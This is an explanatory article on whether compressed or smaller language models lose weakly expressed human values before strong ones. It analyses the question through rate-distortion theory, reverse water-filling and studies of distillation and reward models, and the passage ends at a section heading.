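# Do learners with limited capacity drop weakly expressed human values before strong ones?

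## What does it mean for a learner to drop a value?

Language models learn human values from the text they train on and from people's judgments of their answers. A value here is a consistent tendency of a person or group to judge some outcomes or actions better than others. Developers often turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. The smaller model can't keep everything the large one learned, and some of what it loses may be values.

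A learner *drops* a value when it uses none of its storage for that value. Suppose that in one small community, the relatives of someone who has died avoid the person's name for a year. A large model that helps outsiders write condolence letters to such families leaves the name out of 19 letters in 20. Its developer then makes a smaller copy. If the copy leaves the name out of 14 letters in 20, the custom has blurred. If it puts the name in every letter, as a model never trained on the custom would, it has dropped the value.

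The conjecture is that a learner short of room treats values unequally, keeping the strongly expressed ones nearly intact and dropping the faint ones. The rival view, uniform degradation, is that every value loses the same fraction of its accuracy. Both are claims about the shape of a curve. Put the strength of a value's signal in the training data, $s$, on the horizontal axis, and on the vertical axis put its retention:

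$$\rho(s) = \frac{\text{accuracy of the small model on the value}}{\text{accuracy of the large model on the value}}$$

Under uniform degradation, the curve is a flat line, at say 0.8, that falls as the model shrinks. Under the conjecture, it stays at zero up to some threshold and then climbs towards 1, and shrinking the model moves the threshold to the right. The reason to expect a threshold comes from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression. For one common measure of error, the optimal rule (reverse water-filling) gives no bits to the faintest components. Real curves could easily fall between the two, sloping upwards without touching zero. Such data would show that weak values degrade more than strong ones, but not that they vanish.

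### Four kinds of weakness

A value can be weakly expressed in the data because few people hold it. It can also be widespread but rarely mentioned, since people seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted. Some values are mild preferences that show only when nothing else is at stake. And some people act on a value so erratically that their choices look close to random. The mourning custom is weakly expressed because it has few holders and little is written about it, yet its holders may care about it more than about anything else a model could get wrong.

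Training has no direct access to these distinctions. What training works on is a loss, a single number that totals the model's errors over all its examples and that each training step tries to lower. Reward models give the clearest illustration. A reward model scores how good a response is, and it learns its scores from comparisons in which people saw two responses and picked one. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry formula:

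$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. The probability that a person picks one over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. It is even when the scores are equal, and the higher-scoring response is almost certain to be picked when the gap is wide. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made.

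Suppose annotators pick the letter that respects the custom in 55 per cent of comparisons. One annotator in ten may always pick it while the other nine choose at random (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55). Every annotator may instead lean towards it very slightly, or all of them may firmly support the custom but misread the letters so often that 45 per cent of their picks are wrong. If the data do not record who made each pick, the loss is lowest at the same score gap, about 0.2, in all three situations. The model learns a mild preference but not which situation produced it.

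Even methods designed to find minority preferences can fail to separate preferences that few people share from preferences that people express hesitantly. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, identifies minority examples by combining each annotator's confidence with the stability of the verdict between annotators, so it can group the two kinds together. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on reward models for users with differing tastes, observes that a model trained on everyone's data together tends to learn the majority's preferences, because the majority supplies most of the data. A minority's preferences can be lost this way in a model of any size. Such aggregation loss looks like dropping, but extra capacity would not fix it.

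### Counting in bits

Rare mention works on the loss in a different way from the other three kinds of weakness, and information theory makes the difference easy to see. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable something is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A pick that goes 55 to 45 has 0.993 bits, so it is almost as unpredictable as the coin. *KL divergence* measures the price of a wrong belief, in extra bits per observation, when the truth is $P$ and the model predicts with $Q$:

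$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Treating the 55-to-45 pick as a coin toss adds about 0.007 bits of loss per comparison, while treating a 90-to-10 pick that way adds 0.53. Modeling the faint preference correctly across a thousand comparisons therefore lowers the total loss about as much as modeling the clear one correctly across fourteen. The total reduction is the number of comparisons multiplied by the average reduction per comparison. Rare mention lowers the number of comparisons, and the other weaknesses mostly lower the reduction from each.

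*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the degree to which two variables are "coupled". It is zero if they are independent and large if each determines the other. A model's *capacity* is how many bits of information about its training data it can store, so it limits the mutual information between the data and the trained weights. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each cannot hold more than 16 billion bits, and the usable amount is smaller.

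Developers have three main ways of making a model smaller. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) defines *quantization* as representing weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the maximum amount of information the weights can store to a quarter. *Pruning* deletes the parts that contribute least to the model's output, from single weights up to whole layers. *Distillation* trains a new, usually smaller student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities.

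Distillation can also cause losses that are unrelated to the student's size. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's predictions without acquiring all of its behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a lossy projection in which training constrains the student only on the outputs it compares, for the prompts it uses. If none of those prompts involves writing a condolence letter, training does little to preserve the mourning custom, even in a student with ample capacity.

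When bits are scarce, the strength that matters is how much the next bit spent on a value would reduce the loss, not the total reduction the value offers. In *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, Stiles and Wornell (2026) trained an image encoder to serve two tasks. Predicting a shape's horizontal position was common (weight 0.75) and allowed moderate precision, while predicting its vertical position was rare (weight 0.25) but allowed much finer precision. With few bits available, the encoder preserved horizontal position better. Above roughly 5.3 bits per image, close to the crossover their theory predicted, it preserved vertical position better. When they swapped the roles of the two positions, the effect also swapped.

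If values behave the same way, a rare custom with exact rules could rank below a common but vague courtesy in a very small model and above it in a somewhat larger one. The horizontal axis of the retention curve would then depend on capacity. However, the budget in this work limits what the encoder keeps about each image, not how much the network stores in its weights. Stiles and Wornell also built the task pair to produce the reversal and leave open how common such pairs are in practice.

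### Accuracy is not retention

A small model that does badly on weakly expressed values has not necessarily lost more of them than of strongly expressed ones. If a large model gets 90 per cent of test questions right on a strong value and 30 per cent on a weak one, while a smaller copy gets 60 and 24, the smaller copy has dropped 30 points on the strong value and only 6 on the weak one.

| | Strong value | Weak value |
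|---|---|---|
| Large model | 90% | 30% |
| Small model | 60% | 24% |
| Points lost | 30 | 6 |
| Retention | 67% | 80% |
| Retention above a 25% chance level | 54% | none |

Someone who tested only the small model would see scores of 60 for the strong value and 24 for the weak one, and conclude that it neglects the weak value. But retention is higher for the weak value, so the conjecture fails on that measure. Correcting retention for chance, as in the bottom row, reverses the ranking again. If every question has four options, blind guessing scores 25 per cent, so the large model knew only a little about the weak value and the small one knows nothing. With these numbers, the ranking flips at a chance level of 15 per cent, so a study that reports retention without the chance level could support either side.

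Much of what researchers report about minority views is an absolute shortfall. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), for instance, had models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time, and every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. This result doesn't show whether a smaller model would widen the gap. Testing that would require dividing each model's score on minority opinions by a larger model's score on the same opinions.

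It is also hard to tell whether a silent learner has dropped a value, because a model can represent information that it fails to produce. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 open models on figures from ten mythologies. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations, identified the right culture 79 per cent of the time on average. The models chose the right name from ten options 67 per cent of the time, but produced it unaided only 26 per cent of the time. From the unaided answers alone, a user would have concluded that the models had lost most of these names.

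Model size affected naming accuracy much more than probe accuracy. Between the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 1.2-billion one, naming accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.09, a retention of 36 per cent. Probe accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.79, a retention of about 90 per cent. The probe figure overstates how much the small model retained, because a classifier that sees only the letters of a name already scores 0.60. Measured from that baseline, retention is nearer 68 per cent, which is still well above the figure for naming. These results concern facts about gods rather than values, but the same caution applies to values. A model that never mentions a custom may still encode it, and then it has not dropped the custom in the strict sense.

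### Has anyone tested it?

The conjecture takes a result about signal compression and applies it to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Few works connect the two subjects. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies rate-distortion ideas to alignment, but it locates the bottleneck in people, who compress their values into judgments and their judgments into ratings. On that account, a value can be lost before the data reaches any model.

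Arumugam and colleagues limited the information passing from a learner's beliefs to its actions by penalizing each unit. When their algorithm chose among three options with average rewards of −1, 0 and 1, raising the penalty made it drop the worst option first, then the middle one. At very high penalties, it chose at random. One system can therefore show something like both curves, dropping options in order when capacity is scarce and losing all distinction between them when it is scarcer still. However, the options it dropped were the ones with lower rewards, and a weakly expressed value isn't necessarily a bad one.

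A direct test would train models of several capacities on the same data, measure many values in each, and sort those values by how strongly the data expressed them. No published study appears to do all of this, though one may exist outside the preprint literature. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for research on training dynamics, lists the question of which cultures models are most prone to erase, and how the harm varies with scale, as an open problem.

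*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) comes closest to testing whether learners with limited capacity drop weakly expressed values first. It compared models with the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire whose latest wave covers 66 countries and territories, using 144 of its questions. Each model estimated what share of people would choose each answer, and the study scored how closely those estimates matched each country's real shares. Among five Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, agreement rose with size, except in the 1.5-billion model. So capacity does seem to affect how well models estimate what people value. But the scores are averages over questions, so they don't separate strongly expressed values from weak ones.

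*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a very strong correlation between how much web content a country has and how well models agree with its values. Model size alone did not explain alignment. Web content is a crude proxy for signal strength, since the study estimated it from each country's main language. Still, plotting each country's retention in the Qwen2.5 scores against its web content would be an easy first look at how retention varies with signal strength, and neither study does this.

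Other work on size offers little support for the idea that bigger models simply hold more of people's values. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found no convincing effect of size on how well models capture moral differences between cultures. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared at least three sizes in each of three model families and found no systematic link between size and endorsement of such limitations. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models moved further from a representative human baseline as they became more capable. These results don't refute the conjecture, because how closely a model agrees with an average person is different from how much it retains of what it was taught. They do suggest that capacity is only one influence among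 several, and perhaps not the largest.

Later training can also cause a model to lose a value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested how further fine-tuning affected compassion, a value instilled midway through training. On non-English test items, the starting model scored 38.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on coding examples raised the score to 48.6 per cent, while fine-tuning on the Dolly instruction set cut it to 22.9 per cent, 59 per cent of the starting score, with no reduction in the model's size. Anyone comparing a large released model with a small one would have to rule out differences in later training before attributing a difference in values to capacity.

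Compression studies avoid much of that problem because they start from a single model, but they tend to report averages. *UniComp* (2026) scores pruned, quantized and distilled models on truthfulness and fairness, and averages the items within each subdimension, so the loss of one value could be hard to see in the average if the others stayed the same.

Two papers on preference models examine what happens as the preferences to be learned become more complex or varied. *MOSLIM* (2025) trained reward models of several sizes and found that larger ones helped most on the more complex preference data. *PrefMoE* (2026) held the number of comparisons constant while raising the number of annotators from 10 to 100. A model with one shared encoder got much worse, while a model that routed different preferences to different subnetworks barely changed. The paper's explanation is that conflicting judgments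 keep the shared encoder from capturing any single preference faithfully, which amounts to uniform degradation. However, the paper measured an average score over simulated control tasks, which would also fall if the encoder had kept the most common preferences and lost the rest.

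## Why does optimal compression discard weak signals first, and when does it not?

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, studies how few bits can describe something when the description may contain errors. An encoder sees the original and writes down a limited number of bits, from which a decoder rebuilds an approximation. *Distortion* is the average error between the two. For an original $X$ and a reconstruction $\hat X$, the rate-distortion function is

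$$R(D) = \min_{\hat X:\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat X)] \le D} I(X;\hat X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $d$ is whatever measure of error one has chosen. The same problem can run in reverse, with the number of bits fixed and the error to be made as small as possible. That version suits a learner with limited capacity. The choice of $d$ largely settles whether weak signals go first.

Suppose a learner keeps a profile of every person it has read about, recording how strongly that person favours each of four values. In this invented example, the scores vary most for privacy (a variance of 16), followed by courtesy (4), thrift (1) and a mourning custom (0.25). The scores are normally distributed and independent of one another, and the decoder already knows the average for each value. The learner can use an average of 3 bits per person. It can give a value a fraction of a bit because it encodes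 many people together and the limit applies only to the average.

### Splitting three bits among four values

With no bits at all, the decoder's best guess for a score is the average, and the squared error equals the variance $\sigma^2$. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) score, the smallest error that $R$ bits can achieve is

$$D = \sigma^2\, 2^{-2R}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad R = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

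so each bit cuts the squared error to a quarter. With several independent scores, the task is to choose errors $D_i$ that minimize the total $\sum_i D_i$ while the bits add up to the budget $R$. No $D_i$ may exceed $\sigma_i^2$, since that would mean spending a negative number of bits. The Lagrangian, which adds the budget to the objective with a price $\mu$ per bit, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i D_i + \mu\left(\sum_i \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i} - R\right)$$

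Setting the derivative with respect to $D_i$ to zero gives

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{2 D_i \ln 2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_i = \frac{\mu}{2\ln 2} = \theta$$

The variance has disappeared, so every score that receives bits ends up with the same error $\theta$, the water level. A score whose variance is already below $\theta$ can't be brought up to that error, so it stays at $\sigma_i^2$ and receives nothing:

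$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \max\left(0,\; \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right)$$

The bit budget determines $\theta$, and this solution is called reverse water-filling. Wang and Gündüz (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, derive it by instead minimizing the bits for a given total error, and show that the solution is unique.

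The rule is easier to understand if we imagine allocating the rate budget in small increments. Each increment reduces a score's error in proportion to the error that remains, so the next one should always go to the score with the most error left. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (2026) uses the same principle to divide bits between regions of a spatial field. At the optimum, a small increase in bits would reduce error by the same amount in every region that receives bits, so those regions share a common water level.

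In the four-value example, the first bit goes to privacy and lowers its error from 16 to 4, the same as courtesy's. The next two bits are split equally between privacy and courtesy, lowering both errors from 4 to 1. This uses up the budget and leaves the water level at 1.

| | Variance | Bits (optimal) | Error | Retained | Bits (equal split) | Error | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 | 2 | 1 | 94% | 0.75 | 5.66 | 65% |
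| Courtesy | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.41 | 65% |
| Thrift | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Mourning | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 65% |
| Total | 21.25 | 3 | 3.25 | | 3 | 7.51 | |

The equal split is uniform degradation, and it more than doubles the total error. "Retained" is the share of a score's variance that the profile reproduces, $1 - D_i/\sigma_i^2$. Under reverse water-filling, it depends on the variance as follows:

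$$\rho(\sigma^2) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\theta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the conjectured retention curve, except that retention rises gradually above the water level instead of jumping. A value with a variance 1.25 times the water level would be only 20 per cent retained, one at twice the level would be half retained, and one at ten times the level would be 90 per cent retained. Optimal compression therefore discards the weakest values, partly retains a wide range above them, and keeps only the very strong ones nearly intact.

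The mourning custom has the smallest absolute error of the four. Dropping it produces an error of only 0.25, the most it could lose. The penalty is small because squared error counts errors on weak and strong values on the same scale, regardless of how much of the weak value is left.

A larger budget brings in the missing values one at a time. Thrift starts to receive bits once the budget passes 3, and the mourning custom once it passes 6. At 6 bits, the split is 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cutting the budget from 6 bits to 3 removes all record of thrift and takes one bit each from privacy and courtesy. Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks*, prove that such a description can be written in stages so that the first 3 bits of a well-designed 6-bit profile are as good as a profile designed for 3 bits. Their proof works because adding bits only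 lowers the water level, so no stage has to undo an earlier one.

Knowing the optimum is different from reaching it by training. One kind of network behaves in much the same way. A variational autoencoder turns each input into a short list of noisy numbers and rebuilds the input from them, and its training loss penalizes the information that the list carries. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) gives the exact condition for the simplest version, in which all the maps are linear. The network discards a direction in the data when the direction's strength, an eigenvalue $\zeta_i^2$, satisfies

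$$\zeta_i^2 \le \beta\, \eta^2$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\eta^2$ is the variance of the decoder's noise. As the threshold rises, the network loses directions in order of strength until none is left.

Something similar happens in larger networks. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes an image model in which 378 of the 512 numbers in the list carried no information, and argues that the penalty turns particular numbers into pure noise instead of weakening them all. That model's decoder could predict much of each image from neighbouring pixels, so it needed little information from the list, and the weakness of the lost signals only partly explains why they were lost. Like the encoder of Stiles and Wornell, these networks limit only what they keep about each input.

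### Other measures of error

Suppose the learner's designer cares about the mourning custom and counts each unit of squared error on it 16 times. The derivation barely changes. If $w_i$ is the weight on value $i$, the optimal error becomes

$$D_i = \min\left(\frac{\theta}{w_i},\; \sigma_i^2\right)$$

so what counts is whether the *weighted* variance $w_i\sigma_i^2$ exceeds the water level. The mourning custom now has a weighted variance of 4, the same as courtesy. The water level rises to about 1.59, and the split is about 1.67 bits for privacy, 0.67 for courtesy, none for thrift and 0.67 for mourning. The custom goes from nothing to 60 per cent retained. Courtesy falls from 75 to 60 per cent and privacy from 94 to 90. Total unweighted error rises from 3.25 to 4.27. With this budget, any weight above 4 would have kept at least a trace of the custom.

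In practice, the weighting may not be anyone's deliberate choice. When people quantize a language model, they usually try to preserve each layer's outputs on a set of sample inputs. Babaoglu and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted squared error on the layer's weights, where the sample inputs determine the weighting, and that a change of coordinates turns this into the unweighted problem. If no sample text touched on mourning, the parts of the layer that matter only for mourning would get almost no weight.

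How common a value is can also act as a weight, but this depends on how the learner pays for its bits. Wang and Gündüz analyse a population made of groups, where group $k$ has share $\pi_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. They minimize the average number of bits per case, so a group's share multiplies both its error and its cost. In the stationarity condition

$$-\frac{\pi_k}{2D_k} + \lambda \pi_k = 0$$

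the share cancels. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population gets exactly as many bits per member as it would if it made up half. A learner that writes a profile for each person has no reason to neglect small groups.

Language models store most of what they learn once, in weights that serve every user. The share of people a trait matters for then multiplies the error from dropping it but not the storage it needs, so the share no longer cancels. A trait with variance 16 that matters for 1 person in 100 has a weighted variance of 0.16, which is less than the mourning custom's in the example. A model with shared storage can therefore drop a trait because it is rare, although how language models divide their capacity in practice is an empirical question.

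Another possible aim is to make the *relative* error $D_i/\sigma_i^2$ the same for every value, because nobody's values should be distorted more than anyone else's. With 3 bits, each value then gets 0.75, and 65 per cent of each survives. Minimizing either the sum of the relative errors or the largest of them gives this same result, uniform degradation. Uniform degradation is therefore also optimal for someone who counts a 10 per cent loss on a faint value as equal to a 10 per cent loss on a strong one. *λ-VAE* moves in this direction by matching the noise in each dimension to the strength of that dimension's signal, and fewer dimensions collapse.

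Under some measures, the two policies perform equally well. *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions* (Xu, Huang and You, 2026) contrasts a limit on total error, which leads to reverse water-filling, with a limit on the volume of the error, which for independent scores is the product of the $D_i$. In the example, the variances multiply to 16, and any allocation of 3 bits that wastes none of them reduces the product to 0.25. The optimal, equal and weighted splits all reach that figure.

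Logarithmic loss is just as indifferent, which matters because it is the loss that language models train on. Here the decoder outputs probabilities for what the original might have been, and pays $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the truth. Xu and colleagues prove that the fewest bits needed to bring this loss down to $E$ is

$$R(E) = H(X) - E$$

for any source with finite entropy $H(X)$. Each bit buys one bit of improvement, wherever it goes. Their proof for discrete sources uses a strikingly crude scheme, which reveals a random fraction of the cases perfectly and erases the rest. That scheme is optimal, and so is one that blurs every case evenly if it uses the same number of bits. Logarithmic loss on the thing being stored therefore doesn't predict which values will go.

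It would be too quick to conclude that language models have no reason to drop weak values. A language model's log loss falls on the text or choices it predicts, while its limited storage holds the regularities behind them, and a single stored regularity can improve many predictions. In the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, treating two responses with a small score gap $\Delta$ as equally good costs about

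$$\frac{\Delta^2}{8 \ln 2} \approx 0.18\,\Delta^2 \;\text{ bits per comparison}$$

The approximation agrees with the exact calculation for the 55-to-45 preference. Halving the gap cuts the extra log loss to a quarter. For weak preferences, log loss on the predictions therefore acts like a squared error on what the model stores, weighted by how often each preference comes up, and reverse water-filling applies again. The approximation fails for strong preferences. At 90 to 10, it overstates the extra loss by more than 60 per cent.

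A learner may also keep only the information that helps it predict something else. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) analyzes a case with two components. With little capacity, the best code describes one combination of the inputs and ignores the other. It starts to use the second component at a critical capacity, where the relevant information the first can still add has fallen to the maximum the second could add. So there is still a threshold, but it ranks components by relevance, not variance. If people's views on privacy didn't help the learner predict what it had to, it could drop privacy first, despite its variance of 16.

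### Copies that must look like the original

Reverse water-filling produces profiles that vary less than the people they describe. In the example, the reconstructed privacy scores have a variance of 15 instead of 16, and the courtesy scores 3 instead of 4. The thrift and mourning scores have no variance, because every profile gives the average for both. Anyone comparing the set of profiles with the real population would quickly notice the missing variation.

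Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources*, add the requirement that the distribution of the reconstructions nearly match that of the originals. Engineers call this a perception constraint because it makes compressed images look realistic. They prove that when the limits on error and on mismatch between the distributions both bind, *every* component receives a positive number of bits, however small its variance. If only the error limit binds, the solution is ordinary reverse water-filling. If the error limit is slack, no component receives any bits, because the decoder can generate realistic profiles without information about the actual people. The result holds whether the mismatch is measured by KL divergence or Wasserstein-2 distance.

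The reason lies in what a guess costs. A decoder that has to produce realistic variety can't put the average in every profile. If it knows nothing about a score, it must draw one at random, and the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$, twice what the average would have cost. With $R$ bits it can produce scores whose correlation with the real ones is $\sqrt{1-2^{-2R}}$, and the error is

$$D = 2\sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - 2^{-2R}}\right)$$

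This curve falls infinitely steeply at $R = 0$, so a tiny fraction of a bit helps more on a value that has none than on a value that already has some. Leaving any value with no bits is therefore never optimal.

With 3 bits and an exact match required, the formulas of Qian and colleagues allocate about 1.82 bits to privacy, 0.91 to courtesy, 0.24 to thrift and 0.02 to the mourning custom. The total error is about 3.87. Keeping the old split of 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits and filling in the other two values at random would leave a total error of 4.59.

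On this account, weak values are retained less well than strong ones, but the retention curve never reaches zero, so none is lost entirely. With 0.02 bits for the mourning custom, the reconstructed scores have a correlation of 0.18 with the real ones, so the profiles show about the right number of people who care about the custom but mostly misidentify who they are. At still smaller budgets, the bits go in proportion to the *square* of the variance, which would give privacy 4,096 times as many as mourning.

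This case may be closer than the plain one to how people use language models. A model that samples its answers doesn't return the average answer every time, and its training rewards it for getting the frequencies right. Its output could pass a check for variety even if the model had almost lost the link between a view and the people who hold it.

### Where people's values depart from the example

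The example assumes that values are independent, but real values come in correlated clusters, so the water-filling rule applies only after a change of coordinates. One first finds the *eigen-directions* of the data, which are uncorrelated combinations of scores, and then gives bits to those, as in the proof by Babaoglu and colleagues. An eigen-direction may not correspond to anything we have a name for.

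Suppose people who guard their privacy also tend to avoid naming the dead, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, and leave everything else as it was. The two eigen-directions that mix privacy and mourning have variances of 16.16 and 0.09. The large one gets about 2 bits and the small one gets none. Yet the error on mourning falls from 0.25 to about 0.10, so the learner still keeps 61 per cent of the variance in mourning scores, which is the part that privacy predicts. It will misjudge how someone mourns if they share everything about themselves but would never name a dead relative. When a weak value is correlated with a strong one, a test on typical people may therefore fail to show that the learner has lost what made the weak value separate.

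A value that everyone holds to the same degree has zero variance, so it needs no bits in any profile as long as the decoder already knows the common score. If that score is 5 and the decoder assumes 0, each profile carries a squared error of 25, more than the variances of all four values combined. Storing the common score once would remove this error. The derivation takes the averages as given, so it can't be used to predict whether training will supply them. For norms so widely shared that people seldom mention them, whether the learner acquires the average may matter more than how it divides bits among values.

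People's values also aren't Gaussian, and this can change the ranking itself. Suppose that 99 people in 100 have a mourning score of zero and the hundredth has a score of about 5. The variance is still about 0.25. Recording who holds the custom removes all of the mourning error and takes only 0.08 bits per person on average, because a rare yes-or-no fact has little entropy. Spending 0.08 bits on a Gaussian score would remove only about a tenth of its error. Taking those bits from privacy and courtesy raises their combined error by about 0.12, so the total error falls from 3.25 to about 3.12. The learner now does better by keeping the mourning custom exactly, while thrift, which has four times the variance, still gets no bits.

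Wang and Gündüz prove a general version of this result for a mixture of Gaussians when the rate is close to zero. The reduction in error from that small amount of rate depends on a quantity $\tau^2$, which is at least as large as the largest variance in any direction and can be larger when rare cases are extreme. They also point out a third way of losing information, besides blurring and dropping. For a single score drawn from a mixture of several bell curves, once the allowed error exceeds the variance of the narrowest curve, the best reconstruction uses only a discrete set of values. The learner would then assign each person one of a set of fixed positions. When the rate is close to zero, two positions are enough to get almost all of the possible reduction in error.

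The error calculated for Gaussian scores is still achievable when the scores have another shape. *Rateless Lossy Compression via the Extremes* (No and Weissman, 2014) describes a compression scheme that achieves the Gaussian trade-off between bits and error on any source with finite variance whose long-run averages settle down. Applied to each value separately, the scheme can always bring the total error down to 3.25 with 3 bits. Other shapes may allow a lower error, and as the mourning custom shows, the improvement may come from keeping something weak. If the scores have such heavy tails that the variance is infinite, ranking by variance no longer works. *A Framework for Robust Lossy Compression of Heavy-Tailed Sources* (2024) replaces average squared error with a different measure for such cases.

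### Learners that choose what to learn

*Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) extends the theory from learners that try to reproduce something to a learner that acts. This learner repeatedly picks an action, sees a reward, and gradually finds out which actions earn the most reward. Identifying the best of 1,024 actions, each equally likely to be the best, takes 10 bits of information about the environment. If hundreds of them are nearly as good as the best, most of those bits are hardly worth acquiring.

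Arumugam and Van Roy therefore let the learner choose its own target. In place of the best action $A_\star$, it looks for a target action $\tilde A$ that minimizes

$$I(\mathcal{E}; \tilde A) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\bar r(A_\star) - \bar r(\tilde A)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the environment and $\bar r$ is an action's average reward. The first term counts the bits that the learner must acquire about the environment to identify the target. The second is the squared shortfall in reward, and it takes the place of reconstruction error. A random action needs no bits but may fall far short, while the best action has no shortfall and may need a great many bits. The designer sets $\beta$, the price of falling short. The learner recomputes its target as evidence comes in, using a standard procedure called the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, so what it tries to learn changes with what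 it already knows.

Under this objective, a distinction is worth learning only if it changes the reward. The learner could assign no bits to a custom that is common and obvious in the data if ignoring it barely reduced the reward. Variance and frequency have no direct role. The order in which the learner drops distinctions depends on how the designer defined the reward, as in the three-option simulation by Arumugam and colleagues.

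*The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (Pfäuti, 2023) measures people's attention to inflation as 1 minus the ratio of their remaining uncertainty to their initial uncertainty, both expressed as variances. The share retained in the four-value example is calculated the same way. Attention in the model differs on either side of an inflation threshold. People in the low-attention regime revise their expectations less when news arrives, which is closer to blurring than to dropping.

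*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys learners that aim to learn a simplified model of the whole environment. The choice of error measure determines what such a learner leaves out. One measure lets it ignore any feature that doesn't affect its performance. Another is the largest squared gap, across every action in every situation, between the long-run reward in the true environment and in the simplified one. Because this measure is a maximum and not an average, a situation that almost never arises counts as much as one that arises daily. A designer who wanted rare values to survive compression would prefer it, though it would use capacity on every rare situation, including unimportant ones.

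For the second measure, the survey gives a limit on how much reward the learner can expect to miss over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, if it can acquire only $R$ bits:

$$\sqrt{\bar\Gamma K R} + 2K(H+1)\sqrt{\mathcal{D}(R)}$$

Here $\bar\Gamma$ is a constant and $\mathcal{D}(R)$ is the smallest error that $R$ bits allow. The first term is the loss incurred while learning. It grows with the square root of the number of episodes, $K$, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term is the loss from what the learner lacked the capacity to retain. It grows in direct proportion to $K$, so more experience doesn't reduce its average per episode, but more capacity does.

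## Do networks in training ignore what is too rare?

In theory, a model with shared storage can drop something just because it is rare. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented biographies in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. A made-up birth date is very different from a human value, but researchers can count exactly how many such facts the training data contained and how many the model learned.

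### Filling a knapsack with bits

The paper's theory is a rate-distortion problem in which an ideal learner stores at most $M$ bits about its training data and reaches $F(M)$, the lowest average loss possible within that limit.

Suppose first that the data consist of unrelated facts that all appear with the same frequency $p$. Each stored bit then lowers the average loss by $p$, whichever fact it describes. Loss falls linearly with the number of bits stored until the learner has stored everything, and there is no threshold.

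If web text makes up most of the data, the learner has something else to spend bits on. Let the biographies have a share $r$ of the mixture. The next bit spent on them lowers the loss by $rp$. The next bit spent on web text lowers it by $(1-r)\,|F'_{\text{web}}(M)|$, which is large for a small learner and shrinks as $M$ grows, because the most useful regularities go in first. Gu and colleagues compare this to filling a knapsack with goods that can be cut to size. The best policy is to pack whatever has the highest value per unit of space, so the biographies get nothing as long as

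$$(1-r)\,|F'_{\text{web}}(M)| > rp$$

In practice, the loss on web text falls roughly as a power of model size, $F_{\text{web}}(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$, and its slope is then proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A single fact's frequency in the whole mixture is $f = rp$, so the lowest frequency at which the learner stores it is

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The value of using one more bit on web text sets the threshold, as the water level does in reverse water-filling, but the retention curve has a different shape. Each further bit used on a Gaussian score adds less value than the one before, whereas all the bits of a fact are equally valuable. A fact just above the threshold is therefore stored whole, so the curve is a step.

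### What the models learned

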